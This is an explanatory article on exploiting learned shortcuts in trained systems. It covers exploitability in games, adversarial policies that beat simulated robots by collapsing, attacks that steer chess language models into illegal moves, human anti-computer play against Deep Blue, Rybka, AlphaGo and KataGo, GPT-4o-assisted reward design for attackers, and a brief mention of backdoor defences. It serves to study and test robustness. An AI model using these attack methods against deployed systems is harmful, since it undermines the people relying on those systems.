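# How adversaries exploit learned shortcuts in games and security

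## Learned shortcuts, distribution shift and exploitability

Programs that play games, filter email or carry out users' requests mostly learn their behaviour from examples, such as records of past play, labelled messages, or millions of games against copies of themselves. What they learn works well in situations that resemble the examples but can fail badly in others, and an opponent who discovers where it fails can create those situations deliberately. People have done this to chess engines, Go programs, spam filters and language models, and have long done it to each other. Machine learning theory addresses why trained systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, and game theory addresses how much an opponent can gain against any fixed strategy.

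### Shortcuts

A *learned shortcut* is a rule that a system picks up from training or experience and that gives right answers in familiar situations but isn't the true rule. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected examples from across the field and, as a toy example, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by position.

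Real systems also learn shortcuts that fail in new settings. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass miss cows on a beach. A program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. This was because it had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

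Ordinary testing misses learned shortcuts because developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so a shortcut that works in the first part also works in the second. Only a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use, reveals that the system learned a shortcut instead of the rule the developers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets rarely remove the problem, because the extra data contains the same regularities. They also describe an adversarial attack as a test on the worst possible shifted data for a particular model, and an opponent in a game has a reason to run such a test.

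### Best responses and exploitability

A *policy* is a rule that gives a player's move, or the odds of each move, in every situation. In a *two-player zero-sum game*, whatever one player wins, the other loses. The *best response* to a fixed policy is the policy that scores highest against it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, playing a Nash equilibrium policy guarantees a player the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. A policy's *exploitability* is how much more than that value a best response gains against it.

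Exploitability can be calculated by hand in rock-paper-scissors. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0; the value of the game is then 0. Suppose an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Always playing rock earns an average of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 a round, scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, and the opponent's exploitability is 0.25. The equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time and has an exploitability of 0, but it never earns more than 0 on average, even against this opponent. Always playing paper earns more but has an exploitability of 1, because scissors beats it every round.

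(Conventions vary. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for research on games, calls the sum of both players' possible gains NashConv and divides it by two to get exploitability. If both players use the rock-heavy policy, NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is still 0.25.)

Once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a one-player problem, and any method for learning a task can be used to look for a best response. But finding an exact best response requires going through every branch of the game, which is infeasible for large games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, put two-player limit hold'em poker, with about 10^14 decision points, at the edge of what is feasible; no-limit hold'em has around 10^160 and Go roughly 10^170. Researchers still compute the best response exactly for small games, as *NashDreamer* (2026)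 does. For larger ones, *NashPG* (2025) trains a new program to exploit the fixed policy and reports what that program wins.

A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a player is, and the bound can be loose, so failing to find a weakness is weak evidence that there is none. In a simplified form of two-player poker where the true figures are known, the exploiter that Timbers and colleagues built won 98.9% of what a best response would win against a player who acts at random, but only 69% against a player who always calls.

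Match results are an even worse guide to exploitability. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train a program on Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. A near-equilibrium program beat it by 0.72 a game, but a best response would have won about 2.4 a game, slightly more than a best response could win against a player who picks moves at random.

Exploitability also has a defect that matters for chess and Go: it can't distinguish a strong player with a rare weakness from a hopeless one. A superb chess program that loses to one clever line of play scores as badly as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues propose measuring how hard the weakness is to find, for instance by how much training an exploiter needs, which is closer to what people mean by playing strength.

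### Loops, and why self-play can miss things

A rock-paper-scissors loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is an example of *non-transitivity*. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game as a top whose height represents players' strength. The width at each height represents the number of such loops among players of that strength. They found this shape in nine games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted these loops in records of human games from two online chess servers and found the same shape.

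In *self-play*, a program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. Beating the last version does not always mean the program has improved, because strategies can beat each other in a loop. A program that learned only to beat its latest version at rock-paper-scissors would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning every time without improving. Czarnecki and colleagues give this as the reason training needs a population of strategies.

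In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues urge caution about self-play. They trained an *adversary* against one fixed *victim* in simulated robot contests. This produced what they called an *adversarial policy*, which beats that victim by exploiting its specific errors with legal moves, without being strong in general. The victims had trained against many earlier versions of their opponents, but those opponents were all rather alike and none had found the weakness.

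### An opponent who helps to choose the situations

A photograph of a cow stays the same whatever the classifier makes of it. In a game the next position depends on both players. OpenSpiel makes this exact: the probability of reaching a situation is the product of the probabilities of every choice on the way there, and it splits into one factor for the player's own choices and another for everyone else's, chance included. The expected loss from a policy's errors is then

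expected loss = Σ r(s) × c(s), summed over all situations s,

where r(s) is how often play reaches situation s and c(s) is the cost of the error there. In a game like chess or Go, c(s) is how far the policy's move lowers its expected result if both sides play correctly afterwards. (The opponent's own mistakes come off the total.)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a Go program has a single blind spot, a kind of position that correct play would always win but where the program's mistake loses 95% of the time. In self-play the position comes up once in 10,000 games, so the expected loss is 0.0001 × 0.95, or less than one game in 10,000. That is too small to notice in a win rate, and training gets only one example per 10,000 games. Now suppose an adversary loses every ordinary game but can bring the position about in 80% of its games. It wins 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, of them. The adversary has raised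 r(s) by a factor of 8,000 without changing the program or c(s). The circular-group attack on Go programs is a real case of this kind.

However, the adversary controls only one of the two factors in r(s). If the victim's moves never lead towards the blind spot, no opponent can get it there. A policy can be safe in this way without having learned anything close to the right rule for the position it avoids.

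### A chess model that an opponent can steer

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, studied a victim in which both factors are visible. They trained 24 small language models on chess games to test whether the models learned the rules. Each model's input is the list of moves so far, without the board, and its output is a probability for each possible continuation. Moves are written as pairs of squares (e2e4 is a pawn advance). Half the models trained on between 500,000 and ten million random legal games. The other half trained on sensible games, which were either 500,000 high-quality games, eight million played by the chess engine Stockfish, or 16 million played by people on the website Lichess.

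The models with the large training sets passed the usual test, making legal moves in unseen games between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

The attacker plays White and makes only legal moves. At each turn, it checks the probability the model would give its most likely illegal reply to each possible move, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. The model replies with its most likely move. The attack succeeds if that reply breaks the rules, which includes declaring the game over when it is not. Each test began from one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the model's training data.

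The attack succeeded between 97.2% and 100% of the time against models trained on random games. More data helped, but mainly by delaying failure. Models with the simplest training lasted 21 moves on average after training on 500,000 games and about 52 after ten million. Balogh and Jelasity also tried milder opponents. The table shows how often two of the models broke a rule, as a share of games. Both were trained only to predict the next token, which is the next square in the list.

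| White's method | Ten million random games | Lichess games, familiar opening | Lichess games, 30 random moves by each side first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the model itself rates likeliest | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| Moves the model rates least likely | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Random legal moves | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Moves that invite an illegal reply | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |

The Lichess model looks much sounder than the other model in every column except the last. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to its training on good human games, which makes it favour familiar lines of play. In the loss formula, the model's own factor in r(s) makes positions it handles badly less likely to arise. Random openings remove that protection, and the attack success rate rises with their length, from 66.7% after ten random moves by each side to 78.5% after 20 and 86.4% after 30.

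Some of these failures are less interesting than others. For the random-games model in the table, about half of the attacker's successes were false declarations that the game had ended. The Lichess model's failures against White's mildest method were also mostly of that kind, and most human games in its training data had stopped early, usually by resignation. A Lichess model trained to spread its probability over all the legal moves had the highest legality score, 99.98%, yet a variant of the attack succeeded against it in 95.1% of games. But that model also broke a rule in 91.6% of the same openings when it continued them by itself. Models of this type suddenly become unreliable once a game runs past 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data, and games can run that long without an attacker.

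It is unclear what the models use in place of the rules, but the evidence suggests that a poor internal representation of the board doesn't explain their failures. Balogh and Jelasity trained some models to output the position as well as the next move. With the larger training sets, the positions were almost perfect, but the models were hardly any harder to attack. Their choice of move seems not to have depended on this information about the board. Another 24 models with a different design, LLaMA, failed in much the same pattern.

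Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) report a more favourable result in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a larger model on about 525 million positions, with the board itself as input. They left certain kinds of position out of the training data, such as those with three white queens, and then tested the model on them. Its moves were legal 96% to 99.6% of the time on most of the unfamiliar sets, and 90.2% of the time on boards with up to 15 white knights. Move quality held up less well. On the boards with extra knights, the model chose Stockfish's top move 2% of the time, compared with 56.3% on ordinary positions. Having the board as input probably helps a good deal with legality, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody chose the test positions to make this model fail.

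### Accidental shift, chosen shift and tampering

In the table, an opponent who plays whatever the model rates least likely produces many unfamiliar positions but does no better than one who moves at random. Gleave and colleagues found the same with their robots. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games in two kinds of contest and between 30% and 50% in a penalty shoot-out, well below what their trained adversaries managed. A system can therefore pass a test on unfamiliar inputs and still lose to an opponent who searches for the ones that make it fail.

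All of these opponents stay within the rules. Much of the earlier research on attacking game-playing programs instead let the attacker alter what the victim sees, typically by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Gleave and colleagues object that attackers can seldom do this. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot add noise to chosen pixels, and a trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot edit anyone else's. Such attackers have to mislead the victim through their own actions.

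Attackers limited to legal moves still differ in what they know. Balogh and Jelasity's attacker reads the model's probabilities before every move, which an ordinary opponent could not do. The adversary in the robot contests learns only from the victim's actions, over many games against a victim that never changes. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption of a fixed victim as realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it. Where victims can learn, how well an attack works depends on how many of them already know how to counter it, and that number changes as the attack spreads.

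## Human experts against chess and Go engines

In the 1990s and early 2000s, the best chess engines calculated far better than any person but misjudged certain kinds of position. Some players learned to steer games towards these positions through experience and trial and error alone. This style became known as anti-computer chess.

### How a classical engine picks a move

A classical engine builds a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. One move by one side is a *ply*. The tree grows too fast to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and scores each position there with an *evaluation function*, a formula its programmers wrote. The formula counts the pieces, then adjusts for things like king safety and control of the centre. The engine works back from these scores, assuming each side always picks its best option,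 and plays the move with the best result.

The piece-counting formula fails in the same way as a learned shortcut, though it isn't strictly one because people wrote it. Extra pieces usually win games, so counting them usually gives the right answer, except when the extra pieces have nowhere to go.

Limited depth causes a separate problem, the *horizon effect*. The engine does not evaluate anything after the last ply it searches, so a move that only delays a loss can look like a move that prevents it. A position from Go shows this. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. Suppose Black has three stones in a row along the top edge of a 13-by-13 board, ending in the right-hand corner, and White has three directly beneath them. The only empty point touching Black's stones is the one to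 their left, and it is Black's turn.

If Black gives up the three stones now, it loses only those three. If Black extends to the empty point, White plays beneath the new stone and threatens to capture all four. Black can extend nine times before the row nears the far corner, and White then captures the whole row on the 20th ply. A program that searches six plies ahead finds three extensions, three replies and no captures, so it extends. It keeps extending until the capture is within six plies, when it stands to lose ten stones.

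Programmers reduced the problem by making engines search further wherever captures or checks were still possible. This extra search does little for quiet positions, where the danger builds slowly.

### Closed positions and fortresses

When pawns block each other across the board, the position is *closed*. Pieces can't get through, and a useful plan may take 20 moves of regrouping. Every line an engine examines ends in much the same score, so the scores give it little basis for choosing a move. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* describes a typical game, in which Rybka, a leading engine of the 2000s, started a pawn down and the position soon closed. Its opponent, Milov, built up an attack on the king while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late for counterplay.

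A *fortress* is a set-up that the side with fewer pieces can hold indefinitely because the other side cannot break through. The piece count indicates a winning advantage for the other side, and a search of any practical depth does not reveal that the position is a draw.

Open positions suit engines much better than closed ones. In 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost the first game of a match to IBM's Deep Blue. A columnist in The Independent blamed his second move, writing that it was a good move but wrong against a machine because it opened up the game.

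### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Kasparov studied Deep Blue's play after that loss, won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. In the 1997 rematch, he aimed to reach slow, closed positions and to get Deep Blue out of its *opening book*, a store of known opening moves that an engine can play without working them out.

| Game | Kasparov's colour | What he tried | His result |
|---|---|---|---|
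| 1 | White | A quiet opening and slow manoeuvring | Won |
| 2 | Black | A closed opening, in an unusual line | Lost |
| 3 | White | A rare first move (1.d3) | Drew |
| 4 | Black | An opening new to his tournament play, with a blocked centre | Drew |
| 5 | White | The quiet opening from game 1 | Drew |
| 6 | Black | A known error on move seven | Lost |

The plan worked well in game 1, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat. Kasparov gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn, correctly judging that Deep Blue would misvalue the trade. None of his pieces crossed the middle of the board. He later wrote that the strategy had worked perfectly in that game and never again in the match.

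In game 2 Kasparov chose a line that, according to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich in *A new era*, was meant to be missing from Deep Blue's database. The position was closed, as he wanted, but Deep Blue outplayed him. At one point the machine could have won material with a queen move, but after about 15 minutes, five times its usual allowance, it played a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov couldn't believe that a computer had done this and suggested that a person had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute the choice to Deep Blue's search, which was deep enough to show that the queen move gave Kasparov good play in return. The horizon effect appeared later in the game, when Deep Blue made an error that allowed a draw by endless checks, slightly too deep for its search to find. Kasparov missed the draw too, and resigned.

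Deep Blue was stronger partly because IBM's team had prepared for this kind of opponent. The new machine was also twice as fast as the old one, searching about 200 million positions a second. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on its chess knowledge since August 1996, and the team had worked extensively on the kinds of position that computers were known to play badly. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the machine had improved most in these positions, though they had only six games to judge from.

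The strategy also had a drawback for Kasparov, since an opening outside the engine's book can be one the player has little experience with. Both of his losses came in openings he knew mainly from playing against his rival Anatoly Karpov, who favoured them.

People still disagree about why Kasparov played 7...h6 in game 6, a pawn move that allows White to sacrifice a knight for a lasting attack. The sacrifice was well known to be strong. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he played the move knowingly. He assumed that it wasn't in Deep Blue's opening book and expected the machine to retreat its knight, since the attack brings no quick gain that a search would find. Schaeffer and Plaat, going partly by the horror on his face, think he played two moves in the wrong order. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked with IBM, said in a remark quoted by Cape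 Argus (2024) that the team had set Deep Blue that morning to take the pawn, sacrificing the knight, if Kasparov played ...h6. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

Gleave and colleagues assumed a victim that never changes, but Deep Blue's team could change their machine overnight. The match is therefore a poor test of whether anti-computer chess worked against a fixed program. The result is also weak evidence about who was stronger, because Schaeffer and Plaat believed Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his chances.

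### Nakamura and Rybka

Rybka in 2008 was closer to a fixed target. In *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Copeland recalls watching masters play engines on the Internet Chess Club. The masters found what worked by trial and error, while the engine repeated the strategic mistakes of earlier games because it couldn't learn from them.

Nakamura, an American grandmaster, beat the chess engine Rybka in a game with three minutes a side. He let Rybka advance its pawns until they blocked the board completely, then gave up both his rooks for lesser pieces. Rybka was ahead by its own piece count, but rooks need open lines and there were none.

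The fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side with no capture or pawn move. Without it, the position might have stayed closed. An engine that evaluates its position as winning rates a draw as much worse. Once the draw came within Rybka's search depth, Rybka avoided it the only way it could, by pushing a pawn and opening the position. This was a serious mistake. Rybka could still have set up a fortress, but it was very short of time and missed the chance. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and gave checkmate on move 271.

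This game clearly shows that the misjudgement was real and that a person could exploit it without seeing inside the program. It is weaker evidence of how often the method won, because Copeland picked a famous game and the engine had little time to correct itself, averaging two-thirds of a second a move. Draws may have been the usual goal. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, relays a reader's account of Nakamura giving up pieces to block the board in even faster games and then drawing under the fifty-move rule. His opponent was rated 3600 and he was rated 3300, so each draw gained him rating points.

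### How engines closed the gap

Kasparov drew a match 3–3 with the engine Deep Junior in 2003 (FIDE, *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3*, 2003). About a decade later, top players could no longer compete with the best engines. Faster computers had extended the engines' search horizon, and programmers had corrected many of the misjudgements in their evaluation functions. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, the grandmaster Naroditsky wrote that even Magnus Carlsen, the world champion, would stand no chance in a short match against a top engine on decent hardware. Stockfish 5 had a rating of 3290 at the time, and Carlsen's highest was 2882. Taken at face value, this 408-point gap means Carlsen would score about 9% of the points, though human and engine ratings come from separate pools of opponents.

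Naroditsky was about to play Stockfish with the 2008 version of Rybka, the engine that Nakamura had tricked, as his assistant. Rybka now needed a human's help against Stockfish.

### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

The classical method failed at Go for much longer than at chess because nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned one, a *value network* trained on 30 million games of self-play to estimate the chance of winning from a position. A second network, the *policy network*, estimated how likely each move was and directed the search towards the likelier ones. AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's rate, and it was good at the slow, long-term play that had troubled chess engines.

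In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played five games without a handicap against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and won the first three. The American Go E-Journal describes one of Lee's strategies, which he had used without success since game 2. He took secure territory early, let AlphaGo build a large, loose framework, and then invaded it. This worked in game 4, when his 78th move, a wedge in the middle of the board, turned the game in his favor.

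In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's own account of the match, Hassabis (2016) notes that AlphaGo answered with a mistake on move 79. Hassabis, who led the company, wrote on Twitter that the value network's output was still about 70% at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87, as quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). For those eight moves, AlphaGo chose its play using a badly wrong estimate.

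DeepMind later put the chance of anyone playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000, in a post reproduced by History of Information. A search that concentrates on likely moves would probably have explored that move little beforehand, though the figure doesn't prove that this caused the error.

Lee's wedge in game 4 may not have been sound. On the day of the game, forum user apetresc (2016) asked in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* whether the move would have worked if AlphaGo had replied one point to the side. If not, it succeeded only because AlphaGo made a mistake. Lee said afterwards that he had found weaknesses in the program, but he lost game 5, even though AlphaGo made an early move that one commentator compared to its mistake in game 4.

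### Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

Ten years later, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a head start against KataGo, an open-source program that also learned by self-play. They played three games in July 2026, and Shin began each with two extra stones on the board, worth about 18 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and stopped calculating during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

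Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. In game 1, KataGo's second move approached his corner stone from an unusual distance. Son Min-ho, a reporter at the match, quotes Shin's estimate that the move may have lost KataGo about a point. But it also made his month of preparation "useless", and he said he never got to play the game he wanted. KataGo had no information about his preparation, so it can't have chosen the move to disrupt it. Shin kept his lead into the middle of the game, then lost a fight and resigned after 245 moves.

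In game 2 the players followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board. The Korea JoongAng Daily credits KataGo with starting it. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin steered into it after KataGo invaded his corner, and chose a longer variation over a simpler one. Both accounts can be right if KataGo made the invasion and Shin picked the continuation. The sequence gave KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game, and Shin already knew the moves. He eventually fought, cutting a large white group in two on move 102, and won by 4.5 points. He won game 3 by 11.5 points with quiet territorial play. The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

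Steering therefore worked for both players, since KataGo's odd move took Shin away from what he knew and Shin's long sequence brought game 2 back to it. But Shin's wins differ in kind from Nakamura's. In terms of the loss formula, Shin reduced how often he faced positions in which he was likely to go wrong, rather than finding positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo outplayed him in both games he won, gaining about 14 points on him in game 2 and 7 in game 3, but his estimated starting lead of 18.5 points was large enough to cover those gains.

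People have beaten strong Go programs by using the circular-group trick to exploit a blind spot, but Shin won by sound play with a head start. He said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two handicap stones.

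## Simulated robots beaten by opponents that fall over

The masters who beat chess engines online found the engines' weaknesses by playing them repeatedly, since the engines never learned from the games. A learning program can search for weaknesses in the same way. Gleave and colleagues did this with simulated robots in the experiment that introduced adversarial policies, and some of the opponents won without ever standing up.

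### The games and the victims

The contests take place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each player moves a robot by applying forces to its joints. At every *timestep*, one tick of the simulation, it receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. There are four games:

- In You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by reaching the finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails.
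- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, as long as it has stayed near the goal.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids share a round arena, and a player wins by still standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest with four-legged bodies.

Under the original sumo rules, a match was a draw if a player fell before any contact. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so an adversary could win without touching its victim.

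Another research team had built the games and released the trained players used as victims. These players had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps. They were the best available at the time and could beat a range of normal opponents.

### Freezing the victim

When two players learn at once, the same action can have different results over time because the other player is changing too. This makes learning unstable. Freezing the victim removes the problem, because a player that never changes is part of the environment.

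Suppose the rules of the game are a function T(s, a, v), which gives the odds of each next situation when the current situation is s, the adversary does a and the victim does v. A frozen victim always draws v from the same odds in situation s. The adversary therefore faces

T′(s, a) = the average of T(s, a, v) over the victim's possible actions v, weighted by how likely the victim is to choose each one in s.

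The left-hand side no longer includes the victim's action, so the adversary faces an ordinary one-player learning problem. It can learn by trial and error, without knowing T or the victim's policy.

Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes small changes to a policy in favour of actions that did better than expected. This was less than 3% of the victim's training and took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary was rewarded only at the end of a game, positively for a win and negatively for a loss or a draw, and got no reward for standing, running or blocking. The researchers trained five adversaries against each victim from different random starting points and tested the best one over 1,000 games.

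### Winning from the ground

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary falls into a contorted heap and stays there. The runner has a clear path to the finish line but loses its balance and falls without being touched. The adversary wins 86% of games this way, compared with 47% for the normal blocker, which had trained alongside the runner. If the runner and the normal blocker had reached a Nash equilibrium, no other blocker could have beaten the runner more than 47% of the time, so self-play had stopped well short of an equilibrium.

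The adversary in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground and outperformed normal opponents against most victims. Sumo is harder to win this way because a player that falls loses immediately. The adversary in Sumo Humans learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, where it was stable. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than normal opponents did.

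### The blinded victim

A fallen blocker might win because it physically obstructs the runner, or because seeing it disrupts the runner's control of its own body. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed reading typical of a blocker at the start of a game. The blinded runner can't see what the blocker does, but it can still trip over the blocker.

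| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against a normal opponent but almost unbeatable by the adversary. The adversary's collapsed body was therefore hardly an obstacle, and it won by affecting what the runner saw. Results in the other games were similar but less clear.

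The runner's responses to its opponent's body are a learned shortcut. They help against the kind of blocker it trained with but make it fall when the blocker lies in a certain way. An ideal reasoner is never worse off with more information, since it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but the runner never had a reason to learn to ignore a blocker.

### Unfamiliarity is seldom enough

Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the runner's losses, although it had probably met few opponents lying in a heap. Robots that moved randomly or not at all were at least as strange as the adversary, yet they won more than a handful of times only in Kick and Defend. The goalkeeper in that game wins whenever the shot misses, so a kicker with poor aim can lose to a robot that does nothing.

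Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victims' *activations*, the numbers that a network's units produce as it works, over 20,000 timesteps against one normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these and used it to score how probable the victims' activations were when they faced other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activations, but those produced by the random robot were only slightly more probable, and that robot almost never won outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even unfamiliar normal opponents scored as low as the random robot. An alarm based on this score would go off for many harmless opponents.

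### How much the adversary controls

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of its input. The adversaries did much worse in Sumo Ants than with humanoids, and an ant's joint positions take up only 15 numbers in the victim's input, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. But a four-legged ant is presumably also harder to knock off balance than a two-legged humanoid, which could explain some of the difference.

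*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested the usual attack in a version of a game called Simple Push. Two players move around two landmarks, and only one player, the defender, knows which landmark is the real target. The attack found no adversarial policy at first. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other any of 50 meaningless signals, which changed each player's input but not the physics or the scoring, and the attack worked. An adversary in the defender's role scored almost twice as much as a normal defender, while one in the other role needed about 20 million timesteps to match a normal player. They attribute this difference to the defender's opponent having to watch the defender to work out where the target is, which makes the opponent easy to mislead.

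Size isn't the only factor, since adversarial policies also exist in Laser Tag, a simple grid game, with nothing added to it. But some victims there resisted the attack, and a successful attack took just under 15 million timesteps on average. That was nearly 60% of the victim's own training, compared with less than 3% for the attack on the humanoids.

### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. However, a runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against normal blockers. Another runner, trained against the adversary in some games and a normal blocker in others, chosen at random, kept more of that skill. The normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, about ten percentage points more than before the retraining.

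Gleave and colleagues froze each retrained runner and repeated the attack, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. They also beat the original runner. They won by lying flat and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had never needed to touch it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had blocked attacks that work by confusion, and hoped that more rounds against a wider range of opponents would help further. One round in one game is weak evidence for that. Czempin and Gleave later trained victims against populations of opponents, which made the victims harder to exploit in Laser Tag but multiplied the computation needed for training.

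### Attacks with more guidance

Attacks of this kind later beat much stronger victims, including the Go program KataGo. The robots also remain a standard test. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the same released players to study defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an opponent can trigger with particular moves. Newer robots might be steadier, such as the simulated humanoid boxers in *RoboStriker* (2026), which learn tactics by self-play while a separate system handles balance. They did well in tournaments against other trained boxers, but that doesn't show they would resist an adversary, because Gleave's victims had also done well against normal opponents.

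The first adversaries learned only from wins and losses. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave theirs more guidance with a method called ARCS. In each of four rounds, the language model GPT-4o wrote code for four reward functions, and an adversary trained briefly with each. GPT-4o then used the training records to pick the best function, and the next round's functions built on it.

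ARCS then looks for *critical states*, the moments when a mistake by the victim is most harmful to it. A second program learns to pick 20 to 40 moments when replacing the victim's action with a random one does the most damage. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim failed in 52% of games without interference, 57% with random actions at arbitrary moments, and 79% with random actions at the chosen moments. The attacker then trains further, with extra reward at critical states when small changes in what the victim sees cause large changes in what it does.

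| Contest | Reward for winning only | Rewards written by GPT-4o | GPT-4o rewards and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 87% | 91% |
| Three motorway driving tasks | 27–33% | 51–53% | 54–60% |

The figures are attack success rates, and the first column is a re-run of Gleave's attack. In You Shall Not Pass, the re-run succeeded 51% of the time, far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported, and the full ARCS method only gets back to the original figure. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a weak re-run. (Gleave and colleagues picked the best of five adversaries, which would explain part of the difference.)

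It is also unclear how many of these wins are adversarial in Gleave's sense. The GPT-4o rewards for You Shall Not Pass give the attacker credit for keeping its body up and staying in front of the runner, which is just good blocking. Testing against a blinded victim would help separate adversarial wins from good blocking, because a good blocker should do better against a runner that can't see it. The method also needs a copy of the victim whose actions the attacker can override in practice runs, which is more access than Gleave's adversary had.

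In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained adversaries that don't compete with their victims or take part in their task. These adversaries are bystanders in small StarCraft battles and on simulated roads. Because they can't see the victims' rewards, they learn from visible signs that the victims are failing, such as damage and delay. Peng and colleagues report that the bystanders reduced victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four battle maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios.

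### When the other player is a partner

In cooperative games, an adversary can easily lower the victim's score by refusing to cooperate, but this reveals nothing about the victim's weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small game in which both players get the same score. The victim can play A or B. If the adversary plays E, both players get −1 whatever the victim does. Another of the adversary's moves, D, is the right reply to B but a poor one to A.

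If the victim always plays A, an unrestricted adversary plays E, and the victim learns nothing useful because no reply would help. Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be *rational*, meaning its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the victim could have. That rules out E but allows D, and a victim facing D learns to play B more often. Training settles when the victim plays A and B half the time each, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 with any rational partner. In a zero-sum game this requirement makes no difference, because the adversary's best attack is already a best response to the victim.

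Checking every possible partner would be impractical, so the method, *rational policy gradient*, adds a third player called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to score well with the manipulator, which keeps the adversary rational. The manipulator learns to behave in ways that give the adversary habits that work badly with the victim. It is needed only during training.

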